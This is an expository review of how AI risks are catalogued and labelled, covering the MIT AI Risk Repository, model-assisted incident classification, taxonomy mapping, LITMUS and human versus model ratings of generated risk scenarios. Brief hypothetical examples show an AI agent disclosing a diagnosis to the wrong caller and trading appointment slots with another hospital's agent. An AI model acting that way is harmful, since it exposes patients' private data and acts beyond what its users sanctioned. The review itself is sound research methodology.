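The AI Risk Repository is a widely used public database of AI risks, maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. It collects risks described in earlier publications and has released item-level labels for them since 2024. Few of the norms and audits above deal with such labels. People extracted and labelled the risks, so the repository is not itself an AI-generated risk study, but several teams that label risks with a model have reused its categories, its human labels or both.

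### How the MIT repository was built

For *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched for documents that classify AI risks. Their searches and expert consultations produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these with ASReview, a program that learns from the screeners' decisions and ranks the remaining records by how likely they are to be relevant. They stopped once further screening seemed unlikely to find anything relevant, so they did not screen the other 9,343. They kept 43 documents.

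They also report a problem with one of their conditions for stopping, which was that four key papers they already knew about had come up. Because of a bug, the fourth was several thousand records down the queue. When the team switched to a different ranking model, the missing paper was among the first two records. Reporting this helps readers judge how likely it is that the search missed other papers.

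Five authors then copied each document's risk categories and subcategories into a spreadsheet, with quotes and page numbers. They kept the original wording and didn't merge similar risks from different documents, so a risk that ten documents mention takes up at least ten rows.

To label the rows, the team used a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They started with a published taxonomy, tried to sort the risks into it, changed the categories to accommodate whatever didn't fit, and repeated the process until the categories settled. This produced two taxonomies:

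- **The Causal Taxonomy** records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each of the three has an "other" option. The starting point was a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.
- **The Domain Taxonomy** sorts risks by type of hazard or harm into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. It grew out of a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had no place for many risks involving system failures, security flaws or competition between developers.

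In scenario 031 of the booking study, the agent reads a diagnosis to the wrong caller. The scenario would probably be labelled "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment", and would go in subdomain 2.1, on compromised privacy.

The database has more than doubled in size since its release.

| Version | Date | Documents | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 |
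| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

The new documents came from recommendations by experts and the public. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) explains that the spreadsheet includes a public record of every inclusion and exclusion. The team accepted 22 of the 44 documents recommended up to March 2025, but only 9 of the 78 recommended between then and December. An outsider could use the record to check whether the team became stricter or the recommendations became less relevant.

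Because rows repeat, the ranking of risks depends on whether one counts risks or documents. In the April 2025 version of the team's preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), exposure to toxic content accounts for 8% of risks and unfair discrimination for 6%. But 63% of the documents mention unfair discrimination and only 33% mention toxic content. A few documents that divide toxic content into many subcategories could produce this reversal. Readers can check this explanation because each row names its source.

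### One coder per risk

The team checked its choice of documents more carefully than its labels. Before screening began, two authors independently judged the same 23 records and agreed on 21. They also screened a tenth of the full texts in duplicate and agreed on all of them. The labels have no agreement figure. Three authors did the original coding, but each risk was coded by only one of them, who discussed it with the team where necessary.

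From version 2 onwards, a single author has both extracted and coded the risks. If the team has not removed any rows since the first release, 948 of the 1,725 risks, or 55%, entered the database this way.

With only one label per risk, nobody can compute kappa or easily separate changes in the literature from changes in how the coder applies the categories. If the author gradually reads "loss of human agency" more broadly, that category will grow from one version to the next even if the documents haven't changed. The author refers unclear cases to the core team, but this catches only the cases the author recognises as unclear. When the same person extracts and codes a risk, a mistake in the copied text can carry over into the label without anyone else having read the source.

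The labels may still be good, since one experienced coder can be more consistent than several who share the work. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that duplicate coding would reduce the risk of error and that they haven't formally tested whether outsiders can apply the taxonomies reliably. The quotes and page numbers would make such a test fairly easy. Two outsiders could label a random sample of a few hundred rows without seeing MIT's labels, then compute kappa for each pair of coders.

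Two people coding the same risks would probably disagree fairly often, partly because MIT's rules require them to put each risk in the single most relevant domain, even though the domains overlap. For example, one careful coder could put AI-generated disinformation under misinformation, and another could put it under malicious actors. A labelled matrix with one column per domain would preserve both answers.

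### Comparing developers, researchers and incidents

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used the repository to test whether AI developers and researchers worry about the same risks, and whether either group's concerns match the harms that occur. They took the researchers' risks from 967 entries in the MIT repository, with MIT's manual labels, and the developers' risks from model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. For the harms, they used 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports.

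Most of the model cards had little to offer.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 | 461,181 |
| Cards with a section related to risk | 64,116 |
| Cards left after removing duplicate sections | 2,672 |
| Separate risks in the finished catalog | 2,863 |

Developers had left the default template in place in 52,983 of the model cards with a risk section. Rao and colleagues could also track change over time because an earlier team had released a copy of the model cards up to October 2022. The share of cards with a risk section fell from 17.3% in that copy to 13.9% in 2024.

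OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the risks from the cards and sorted them into MIT's seven domains. Since its answers varied, Rao and colleagues ran the classification three times and kept a category only if it appeared at least twice. They did the same for the incidents. If each run were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, at least two of the three runs would be right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

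or about 90% of cases. But the three runs use the same model and the same prompt. If the model misunderstands a category, it will probably do so every time, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

MIT's labels also let the team test the model's accuracy on many more risks than the team could have labelled itself. The model's labels matched human labels on 84% of 50 hand-labelled catalog risks, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 71% to 92%. They matched MIT's coders' labels on 83% of MIT's risks, with a macro-averaged F1 score of 81%. F1 combines precision with recall (the share of a category's true members that the model found), and macro-averaging weights all categories equally, regardless of size. If the model used each domain about as often as MIT's coders did, chance agreement would be roughly 17% and kappa about 0.8.

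This is also some evidence that MIT's own labels are correct, since a second reader using the same definitions usually reached the same answer. But the evidence covers only the seven broad domains, and a model and a person can make the same mistake.

Many of the mismatches involved overlapping categories. For example, one risk was that an ideal system would be used for a purpose its creators didn't intend. MIT's coders put it under system safety and failures, while the model put it under malicious use. Rao and colleagues argue that such cases aren't necessarily errors. They then reviewed every label in their own catalog by hand and judged fewer than 1% to be wrong. That figure is hard to compare with the 84% agreement, because a reviewer can accept a label as reasonable even if they wouldn't have chosen it themselves. Agreement with independently chosen labels is more useful for comparing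 how common different categories are.

The comparison found that developers focus on technical problems such as model limitations, safety and bias, which account for over half of the harms in the incidents. Researchers pay more attention to governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together account for fewer than 15% of incidents. Neither group says much about fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incidents.

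Some of these differences may arise because people labelled the researchers' risks, while a model labelled the other two sets. In the accuracy test, the model put 32 risks under malicious use that MIT had put elsewhere. That is at least 3% of MIT's risks, although errors in the opposite direction may have offset it. Rao and colleagues could make the labelling consistent by using the model's labels for all three sets, since the accuracy test already produced them for MIT's risks.

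The sets also count repeated risks differently. The catalog merges duplicates, so a risk counts once even if thousands of developers mention it, while the repository keeps a separate row for each document that mentions a risk.

The incident data is also biased, because it depends on what journalists cover and what people submit. A gradual loss of human agency, for example, rarely becomes a news story the way a deepfake fraud does. The 15% figure therefore doesn't show that researchers worry about the wrong things. The labelling is less likely to explain the finding on fraud, because fraud is scarce in both the human-labelled and the model-labelled risks.

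### Labelling incident reports automatically

Labelling incidents by hand is slow. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), 214 incidents had labels from a harm taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to label the whole database with MIT's categories.

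The tool sends two requests per incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In the first, the model summarises the reports, identifies the harms, and assigns a domain, a subdomain and the causal labels. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list from the first step, because commentary in the news reports had contributed to misclassifications. The tool also stores short justifications for every decision. Readers can use them to find mistakes, although the stated reason may not be what produced the label.

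Mylius's spot-checks suggest that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for around 20% of incidents. Some ratings were further off. The 20% figure covers only severity, so it doesn't show how often the tool put an incident in the wrong MIT risk domain. Mylius describes the tool as a proof of concept and the resulting trends as illustrative.

The tool uses "the latest version" of Claude Sonnet, so a rise in one category over several months could come from a change of model.

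The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page states that its classifications are automatic, and its counts can be roughly compared with the repository's. Of the 988 incidents with causal labels, 71% are labeled as caused by AI, compared with 42% of the repository's risks, and 97% as arising after deployment, compared with 62%. The deployment gap is unsurprising, because a system usually has to be in use before it can cause an incident that makes the news.

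According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents, which the company Arcola AI classifies with its own language-model pipeline. The Initiative's *incident timeline* lists 13 categories of harm, up from ten in Mylius's account, so comparing severity figures from the two periods also requires care.

There is still little evidence on the accuracy of AI-generated labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared the model's labels with an expert consensus on ten incidents, one from each of the seven domains and three more from the most common domains. That sample can expose obvious problems but is too small to establish an accuracy rate. If the model had matched the experts on eight of the ten incidents, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 49%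 to 94%.

In its *incident view*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative makes the stronger claim that the classifier agrees with the expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, citing a forthcoming article. This is reassuring only if the experts agree well, so the article would need to report how often they did.

### Testing a taxonomy for gaps

Good labels are of limited use if the taxonomy has no category for an important risk. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) tried to test whether their ten risk categories, which they had written from first principles, missed anything. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify statements about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies.

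Jaworski and Sutton took 100 passages that mentioned an AI risk and asked the model to label them freely, without showing it the taxonomy's ten categories. Four replies were malformed. For the other 96 passages, the model produced 107 different labels, many of them minor variations such as "AI fraud exposure" and "generative AI fraud risk". They consolidated these labels by hand into eight themes. Six corresponded to existing categories, and the other two, data governance and model ethics, were close to the categories for regulation and reputation. Jaworski and Sutton concluded that the taxonomy had no major gap.

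The test can detect a common type of risk that the taxonomy lacks, but it could easily miss a rare one. By the Wilson formula used in the alignment audit, a theme that never appears in 96 passages could still make up as much as 3.8% of all such passages. That limit is too low, because the passages came from only 30 reports by 15 companies, and passages from the same company tend to be similar. The sample also contains only risks that companies chose to disclose in text with a recognisable AI term. Whoever consolidates the labels by hand may also fit an unusual one into a familiar theme.

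The test doesn't show that all ten categories are needed. Four never emerged as themes: operational and technical failures, information integrity, environmental impact, and national security. The last two might be missing because each appears in fewer than 3% of the 2025 reports. But operational and technical failure is one of the most common categories in the main results. The model assigned it in 24.2% of the 2025 reports, well over half of the 41.2% that mention any AI risk.

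There are several possible explanations. A report contains many passages, so a category can appear in many reports while being less common among passages. The consolidation may have moved technical problems into another theme, such as model ethics. Or the model may assign the category more readily when given a list that includes it. Jaworski and Sutton printed their full prompts, so readers can see that the model was told to include categories with only indirect support. A table matching each of the 107 labels to its theme would help decide between these explanations.

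A complete taxonomy can also be hard to apply. Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's labels with those of one human annotator using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of labels two raters share by the number of labels that either used. If the annotator marks only cybersecurity and the model marks cybersecurity, regulation and reputation, the score is one-third. The average across the ten risk categories was 0.33. Jaworski and Sutton attribute much of the gap to the model assigning more labels than the annotator did, often valid ones. They also note that, with only one annotator, they can't say how well two people would have agreed.

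### Mapping one taxonomy to another

Teams that use different taxonomies can compare their results only if someone maps their categories to each other. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's attempt to do this. IBM's open-source tools link its own taxonomy, the Atlas, to others, including those from MIT, the US standards agency NIST and the software-security group OWASP.

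The tools store these links in the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM), a table format in which each row lists a category in one taxonomy, a category in another, and the relation between them. The relation is important because linked categories can have different meanings. IBM's entry for hallucination (a model producing false content) lists two related risks, NIST's "confabulation" and OWASP's "overreliance". Confabulation is nearly a synonym, but overreliance means trusting a model too much, which might be a reason a hallucination does harm. A script that treated both as synonyms for hallucination would count cases of misplaced trust as cases of false output.

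A mapping from the booking study to MIT's subdomains might look like this.

| Booking category | Relation | MIT subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy breach | narrower than | 2.1 Compromise of privacy |
| Skill loss | related to | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Skill loss | related to | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Delayed care | no match | none |

Delayed care has no match because MIT's domains mostly describe types of risk, and delayed care is a harm that many of those risks could cause. Mylius had the same problem with physical injury and financial loss, and added a separate harm scale based on CSET's taxonomy. LITMUS, a study in which people and models rated machine-generated risks, avoids part of the mapping problem by using MIT's categories from the start.

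A mapping between taxonomies is itself a set of labels, and two people could assign them differently, so it should include the names of the people who made it, the date, and the version of each taxonomy.

### When the categories change

Version 2 of the MIT repository had 23 subdomains. By April 2025 the repository had 24, because the MIT team had added subdomain 7.6, on risks from interactions between several AI systems. The booking study shows how such a change can mislead. Suppose the study's team generates 100 scenarios one year and labels them with the old categories, then generates 100 more the next year and labels them with the new ones. The numbers below are invented.

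| Subdomain | Year 1, old categories | Year 2, new categories | Year 1, relabelled with new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 AI in conflict with human goals | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 40 | 34 | 34 |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | not available | 10 | 10 |
| All others | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last column shows that only the categories changed. Scenarios such as 074, where the agent trades appointment slots with another hospital's agent, moved to a new category. A reader who compared only the first two columns of numbers would wrongly conclude that lack of capability had become less common and that multi-agent risks were new.

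Four of the ten multi-agent scenarios came from subdomain 7.1 and six from 7.3, and only the labels for individual scenarios show which subdomain each came from. A team that splits a category should therefore publish both the old and the new label for each item, or at least for a sample.

The same problem affects the real data. The AI Incident Database's list of MIT categories still has 23 subdomains, so no incident there can carry the multi-agent label. Someone who compared the database with the current repository could easily conclude that researchers worry about a risk that has never caused an incident.

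Numbering can cause worse errors. In the journal article and the incident database, 4.2 means cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 means fraud, scams and manipulation. On the repository's current web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the two numbers are swapped. A script that matched the database to the web page by number would mislabel all 193 incidents the database lists under 4.3 as cyberattacks and weapons. Matching by name would avoid this, and so would permanent identifiers that the team never reuses.

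Published figures for the size of the repository differ. The online abstract of *The AI Risk Repository* still gives 777 risks from 43 taxonomies, but the full text of the same version gives 1,612 from 65. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives a total of more than 1,700 risks and, further down, the older total of over 1,600. It also counts about 200 new risk categories in version 4, although the totals for versions 3 and 4 differ by only 113. Rao and colleagues' 967 risks from 43 frameworks don't match the published total for any version.

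These discrepancies may have harmless causes, such as rounding or a different rule for counting rows. But repeating Rao and colleagues' comparison requires the exact 967 rows, and a link to a database that keeps changing won't provide them. Slattery and colleagues log and date each update on their website, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative advises users to check the current pages before quoting a count or version number. A team that reuses the data should also archive the copy it used, with the download date and a file hash.

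MIT's data are available under CC BY 4.0 unless a page states otherwise, so anyone may copy, change and republish them, even commercially, as long as they credit the source and indicate any changes. Without such a licence, a team could still read the labels but might need permission to publish a corrected copy or one with its own labels added. The licence doesn't require reusers to state which version they used. It also doesn't cover rights that MIT doesn't hold, so a team that republishes long quotations from the 74 source documents may also have to check the terms of those documents.

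## Studies that asked people and models to rate machine-generated risks

Researchers ask people to rate generated scenarios because a category label shows what kind of risk a scenario describes, but not whether anyone who knows the work would take it seriously. Collecting human ratings takes time and money, so some teams also ask a model to rate the scenarios. La Malfa and colleagues did both for their workplace scenarios.

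### Ratings from workers and from a model

The team used 2,078 task descriptions from 209 jobs in 20 industries. For each task, they asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for up to five risks and got about four on average. They prompted the model to consider three layers: the agent's technical capability, its interaction with people, and its wider effects. The model labelled each risk with the part of this framework it came from. It apparently also labelled the risk's severity, from minimal to critical, and whether the agent would replace the worker (automation) or assist them (augmentation).

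Then 45 workers from ten of the jobs rated scenarios about their own job on ten five-point scales. Two scales covered validity, five covered usefulness in a broad sense, and three covered novelty. La Malfa and colleagues drew ten scenarios per job, and everyone in that job rated the same ten, so the workers rated about 100 different scenarios, or 1.2% of the collection. The paper's figure of 450 evaluated scenarios counts each scenario once for every worker who rated it. Because four or five workers rated each scenario, the team could check whether people in the same job agree.

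Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the LLM judge, rated all 8,356 scenarios on the same scales.

| Scale | Workers (about 100 scenarios) | LLM judge (8,356 scenarios) | Judge minus workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 | +0.78 |
| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 | +0.66 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 | −0.32 |
| Actionability | 3.62 | 3.37 | −0.25 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 | −1.16 |
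| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 | −1.72 |

The last column combines two effects, because the judge is a different rater and rated a different set of scenarios. The ten jobs may not be typical, since they had about 70 scenarios each, while the average across all 209 jobs is 40. The published averages can't separate the two effects. If the judge gave the workers' 100 scenarios an average of 4.03, it would need an average of only 4.82 on the other 8,256 to reach the published 4.81.

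That extreme case is unlikely. Scores can't exceed 5, so an average of 4.81 leaves little room for variation. The standard deviation can be at most

√((5 − 4.81) × (4.81 − 1)) = 0.85,

and the average of 100 randomly chosen scenarios would have a standard error of at most 0.085. The judge would probably have given such a sample more than 4.6. Unless the ten jobs are unusual, most of the gap therefore comes from the raters.

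A labelled matrix of the workers' and the judge's scores would make this argument unnecessary. For each row with both kinds of score, a reader could average the workers' scores and take the difference between that average and the judge's score. The reader could also use these rows to correct the judge's average for the scenarios that no worker read.

They would also show whether the judge and the workers doubted the same scenarios. The five scenarios and two judges below are invented.

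| Scenario | Workers' average | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4.6 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4.2 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3.6 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 3.0 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 4.04 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Judges X and Y have the same average score, but X marks down the scenario that the workers found least plausible, while Y marks down the one they found most plausible. Only X would be useful for screening thousands of unread scenarios.

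The team chose a Google model as the judge because models tend to favour their own output. To test the judge's consistency, they had GPT-4o, from the same family as the model that wrote the scenarios, rate 370 of them again. The two models rarely gave the same score out of five. When the scores were merged into positive, neutral and negative bands, the models agreed on the plausibility of 366 scenarios (98.9%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would still be about zero if both models rated those 366 positive and each rated two of the other four positive.

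The disagreement on exact scores may be more revealing. To average 4.81, the judge must have given at least 81% of the scenarios a 5. If GPT-4o's scores were nearly always in the same band as the judge's but rarely identical, GPT-4o must have given mostly 4s, and its average would be close to the workers' 4.03. This assumes that "rarely" applies to plausibility as well as to the other scales. If it does, the gap between people and model depends largely on which model the team picked.

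### The workplace taxonomy and the released files

La Malfa and colleagues built their taxonomy from scenarios written by gpt-4o-mini, 222 workplace incidents from public databases, and 11 failures from a study in which researchers tested live agents. They started with an existing taxonomy of generative-AI risks. The model sorted its own scenarios into the existing categories, and people sorted the 233 real cases. The team then created new categories or sub-categories for recurring themes among the scenarios and cases that did not fit. The final taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 sub-categories.

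The largest category is erroneous actions by agents, with 30.6% of the generated scenarios. The next is capability erosion, in which workers lose skills or stop checking the agent's work, with 21.3%. The category for geopolitical and security risks comes entirely from real incidents, because the model never produced this kind of workplace risk in more than 8,000 attempts. Real incidents make up only 2.7% of the combined collection, but without them the gap would not have been visible. A released table should therefore have a column for the source of each row.

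To test whether the categories were usable, the team asked 26 workers to classify five scenarios each, using the new taxonomy, its predecessor and MIT's. Workers could also answer that no category fitted. The success rates were 97.7% for the new taxonomy, 96.2% for its predecessor and 96.9% for MIT's, a difference of one or two classifications out of 130. Workers also rated the new taxonomy slightly easier to use than its predecessor, at 5.75 against 5.46 out of 7. The t-test for this comparison treats the 130 ratings as independent, although each worker supplied five. With MIT's taxonomy, 52% of the classifications went into one broad category on system failures, which supports the case for a taxonomy more specific to workplaces.

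None of these figures shows whether two workers would put the same scenario in the same category, and the team's check that the definitions differ in wording and meaning doesn't either. As with MIT's domains, a scenario can fit two categories, such as when a nurse follows an agent's bad advice because she has stopped checking it.

La Malfa and colleagues print the totals for each category, broken down by severity, layer and deployment mode. They refer readers to a project website for a supplement with details of the prompt and ratings, and for the full taxonomy with example scenarios. They don't say whether the website also has the 8,356 scenarios, the individual workers' scores, the judge's replies or the counting scripts, and they don't give a licence or permanent identifier. It is therefore unclear from the paper whether outsiders can make the like-for-like comparison.

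### Testing against risks that shouldn't apply

The workers in that study rated only generated scenarios. None were deliberately far-fetched, so there is no baseline for the 4.03 rating to show how low the workers would have rated an implausible scenario. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) included negative cases. Its system takes a risk from MIT's taxonomy and a description of an AI application, then searches for evidence that the risk is relevant.

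LITMUS first joins the two into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in in-vehicle speech commands". It then works through these steps:

1. A language model splits the claim into smaller claims about parts of the application.
2. The system searches the web for text related to each smaller claim.
3. It classifies each retrieved text as supporting or contradicting the smaller claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true given all of the texts.
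4. It calculates the share of smaller claims that have support. If the share is above 0.5, LITMUS treats the risk as relevant.

Anything else counts as "contradicting", including claims for which the search found nothing useful. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that this label covers both evidence against a risk and a lack of evidence, and advise users to treat the latter as a gap.

The positive test cases came from 200 real incidents. A language model rewrote each one as a short, anonymous description of the application, as if nothing had gone wrong yet. This rewriting can change which application is described. One example in the prompt starts from a study of thousands of malfunctions in robotic surgery, but the rewritten version describes a database tool for monitoring complications. The test case would then link a surgical robot's risk to reporting software.

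The literature search may also make a technology look safer than it is, since researchers often publish methods because they work. The property company Zillow closed its home-buying business after its price predictions proved inaccurate. Given the anonymous version of this case, LITMUS found articles about accurate house-price models and ruled out lack of capability as a risk.

Incident databases don't list risks that are irrelevant to a system, so the team had ChatGPT write five unrelated applications for each of MIT's 24 subdomains, which gave 120 "no-risk" pairs. The team then tested LITMUS and a plain language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with two wordings of every claim. The false-positive rate below is the share of no-risk pairs that a method flagged as risks.

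| Method | Wording | Real risks found, of 200 | False alarms, of 120 | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LITMUS | "is a risk" | 196 | 33 | 27.5% | 0.91 |
| LITMUS | "is not a risk" | 177 | 11 | 9.2% | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | "is a risk" | 199 | 32 | 26.7% | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | "is not a risk" | 200 | 55 | 45.8% | 0.87 |

LITMUS's F1 score stayed at 0.91 with the negative wording, and Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that it is not sensitive to the wording. But it had 22 fewer false alarms with the negative wording and missed 19 more real risks, so at least 41 of the 320 verdicts must have changed. The F1 score is also less impressive given that always answering "risk" would score 0.77 on this test, because most of the cases are positive.

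Every false alarm in the table comes from a pair that ChatGPT wrote, so flaws in those pairs could make the false-positive rate too high or too low.

Some of the "no-risk" labels may be wrong, which would make the false-alarm rate too high. In one of the three pairs printed in the paper, unfair discrimination is labelled "no-risk" for a program that computes credit eligibility purely from records of monetary flows. That is debatable, because a rule based only on money can still disadvantage groups with lower or less regular incomes. If 12 of the 120 pairs were really risks and LITMUS flagged all 12, its false-alarm rate would be 21 in 108, or 19.4%, instead of 27.5%.

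The pairs may also be too easy, which would make the rate too low. The other two printed examples are a lane-change system that uses fixed thresholds and an offline spell-checker with a fixed dictionary. All three examples describe simple rule-based programs, while the rewritten incidents mostly describe AI systems, so a method could do well by detecting which applications involve AI, without assessing their risk.

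LITMUS may well have this weakness. In one example, it uses a passage about AI causing environmental harm in general as evidence that environmental harm is a risk of using AI to understand complex topics. In another, it links toxic content to a system for managing vehicle fleets, with a probability of 0.98, because AI training data scraped from the web often contains toxic text. Evidence this general would support the same risk for almost any AI product. The most important negative cases are therefore ordinary AI products to which a particular risk hardly applies, and none of the three printed pairs is such a case.

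The false-alarm rate has a large effect in practice because most risks in a long taxonomy won't apply to a given product. If four of the 24 risks apply, LITMUS with the positive wording would find 3.9 of them on average and raise 20 × 0.275 = 5.5 false alarms. Only 42% of its warnings would then be correct, compared with 86% in the test.

Publishing the 120 pairs would let outsiders settle much of this. They could drop the pairs whose labels they disagree with and recompute the rate, or add harder cases. The file would be short and, judging by the printed examples, harmless. It should include the prompt and the exact model, since the paper identifies the source only as ChatGPT. Tirupathi and colleagues do print the prompt for rewriting the incidents, and say that a separate benchmark of 269 applications is on GitHub.

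Three experts also reviewed 50 of the system's records. They judged whether each smaller claim was consistent with the application, whether the retrieved text was relevant, and whether the system had correctly classified that text as supporting or contradicting the claim.

| Question | Average agreement between pairs of experts | Unanimous, of 50 | Majority matched LITMUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim consistent | 87% | 40 | 49 of 50 |
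| Text relevant | 67% | 27 | 38 of 47 |
| Classification correct | 62% | 22 | 42 of 49 |

The denominators in the last column vary because the team left out records without a majority. These are probably among the hardest, so leaving them out may make the system look better than it is. The form also showed the system's classification before asking whether it was correct, which may have nudged the experts towards accepting it. On the third question, at least one expert dissented on more than half of the records, which a majority label doesn't show.

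Such disagreement is common when people try to anticipate harm. Tirupathi and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that also found low agreement, one by Wang and colleagues on a tool for people prototyping AI applications and one by Constantinides and colleagues on mobile and wearable AI. Both belong to research on impact assessment, in which a team tries to list a system's possible effects before releasing it. La Malfa and colleagues draw on the same research, including *AHA!* (2023), which generated examples of harm for such assessments, and a 2026 study by Fröhling and colleagues, in which, according to the subtitle, AI agents provide breadth and experts provide judgement. If experts provide the judgement, a release should include each expert's answer, because the disagreements may show where a risk depends on values or on details missing from the description.

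### Twenty-four scenarios with their disputes on record

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) worked on a much smaller scale and documented more. They wrote 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot, based on publicly reported incidents and personal anecdotes, and don't mention using a model to write them. In one scenario, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for nut-free recipes and gets one containing nuts. Each scenario illustrates one of 12 failure modes, such as hallucination or malicious use, from the same group's earlier taxonomy, which La Malfa and colleagues also built on.

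Eight people with training in responsible AI checked whether the scenarios matched their intended failure modes. Five were PhD students, two were master's students and one was an assistant professor. Each scenario went to four of them. They first chose every failure mode that might explain it, then read the team's one-sentence rationale for the intended failure mode and rated their agreement. A scenario passed if at least three of the four agreed, and 21 of the 24 scenarios passed.

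The agreement rule was fairly easy to satisfy. The experts had to agree only that the explanation was plausible, and they had just read an argument for it. If each expert independently accepted 85% of all rationales, whatever their quality, the chance that at least three of four would accept a given one is

4 × 0.85³ × 0.15 + 0.85⁴ = 0.89,

so about 21 of 24 scenarios would pass anyway. The first choices are better evidence because the experts made them before seeing the team's answer. Li and colleagues used them sensibly. When at least three experts had picked a different failure mode for a scenario that passed, the team listed it as a second plausible answer, which happened four times.

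The three failures are the most useful part of the record. In scenario 8, a chatbot reproduces long excerpts from a paywalled news article. The team had intended this as an example of poor output, but the experts saw a problem with how the developer had collected its data, so the team changed its label. The team also relabeled scenario 6, in which the chatbot keeps describing a female doctor to a user who asked for a male one. It kept the original label for scenario 3 after reading the experts' comments.

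The paper includes every scenario, the experts' worksheet and all 24 rationales, so readers can follow these decisions and find errors in them. For example, rationales 5 and 6 appear to be swapped, since number 5 is about the doctor and number 6 is about a refusal to write stories with child characters.

Documenting 8,356 scenarios this way would be impractical, but a team could do it for the hundred or so that people rated.

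### What a high rating is evidence of

When workers rate a scenario about their own job as plausible, they draw on knowledge that the model's developers probably lack. A nurse can tell whether an agent would ever have access to a particular record, or whether a colleague would catch the error. Such ratings help researchers discard nonsense and decide which machine-generated hypotheses to test first. A search like LITMUS adds sources that a reader can open. The plain model was much worse at providing sources, and only a third of the 75 citations that Tirupathi and colleagues checked matched the title of a real publication. When experts independently choose the same category for a scenario, their agreement is evidence that it belongs there.

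However, plausibility is a poor guide to frequency. Li and colleagues also surveyed 960 people in the United States, about 20 for each version of a scenario, and asked some of them how likely the described failure was. Everyone who saw the scenario about students using AI to write essays rated it "very likely". Only one person gave that rating to a scenario, based on a reported incident, in which a chatbot answers a request for a summary with gibberish. Such failures may be as rare as the low ratings suggest, but a team that discarded low-rated scenarios would have discarded a failure that had happened.

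The story format may also raise ratings. Most participants thought the failures they read about were likely, whereas respondents to an earlier survey that asked about risks more abstractly considered most of them unlikely. Li and colleagues suggest that the concrete scenarios made the difference. A language model can easily add convincing detail to any risk. Each added detail can lower the probability of the described event but never raise it, even if the story becomes easier to believe. Teams could measure this effect by having workers rate a one-line version and a detailed version of the same risk.

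The workers and the judge did not rate severity on any of their ten scales. La Malfa and colleagues report that 88% of the scenarios about erroneous actions are of high or critical severity, but this figure apparently rests on labels from the model that generated them. People could rate severity too, and a surgeon's opinion of how badly a surgical error could end would be useful, though it would still be a judgement about an imagined event. LITMUS doesn't estimate severity or likelihood. Its probability of 0.98 for toxic content in fleet management measures how well the retrieved text supports a sentence.

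How original a scenario seems depends on what the rater has already seen. The workers found the scenarios moderately original, at 2.96 out of 5, while the judge gave them 1.80. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the judge recognised patterns from its training text, and they ask whether genuinely new risks might be harder to find with a model. A literature search can't settle that question, because it finds no support for a risk nobody has written about, and LITMUS then classes the risk as irrelevant. Tirupathi and colleagues report this problem for risks from interacting AI systems, on which there is little literature. A better test of novelty would compare each scenario with incident reports and publications that predate it, but outsiders can do this only if the team releases the full text of the scenarios.

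## One open release examined file by file

Most of the rating studies above left out the individual answers behind their averages. Kauk (2026) describes a much fuller release in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The study covers only one risk, so it is easy to go through the files and see what each one is useful for.

### The study and its result

Kauk, a researcher at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, took a question from a survey of AI researchers that Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

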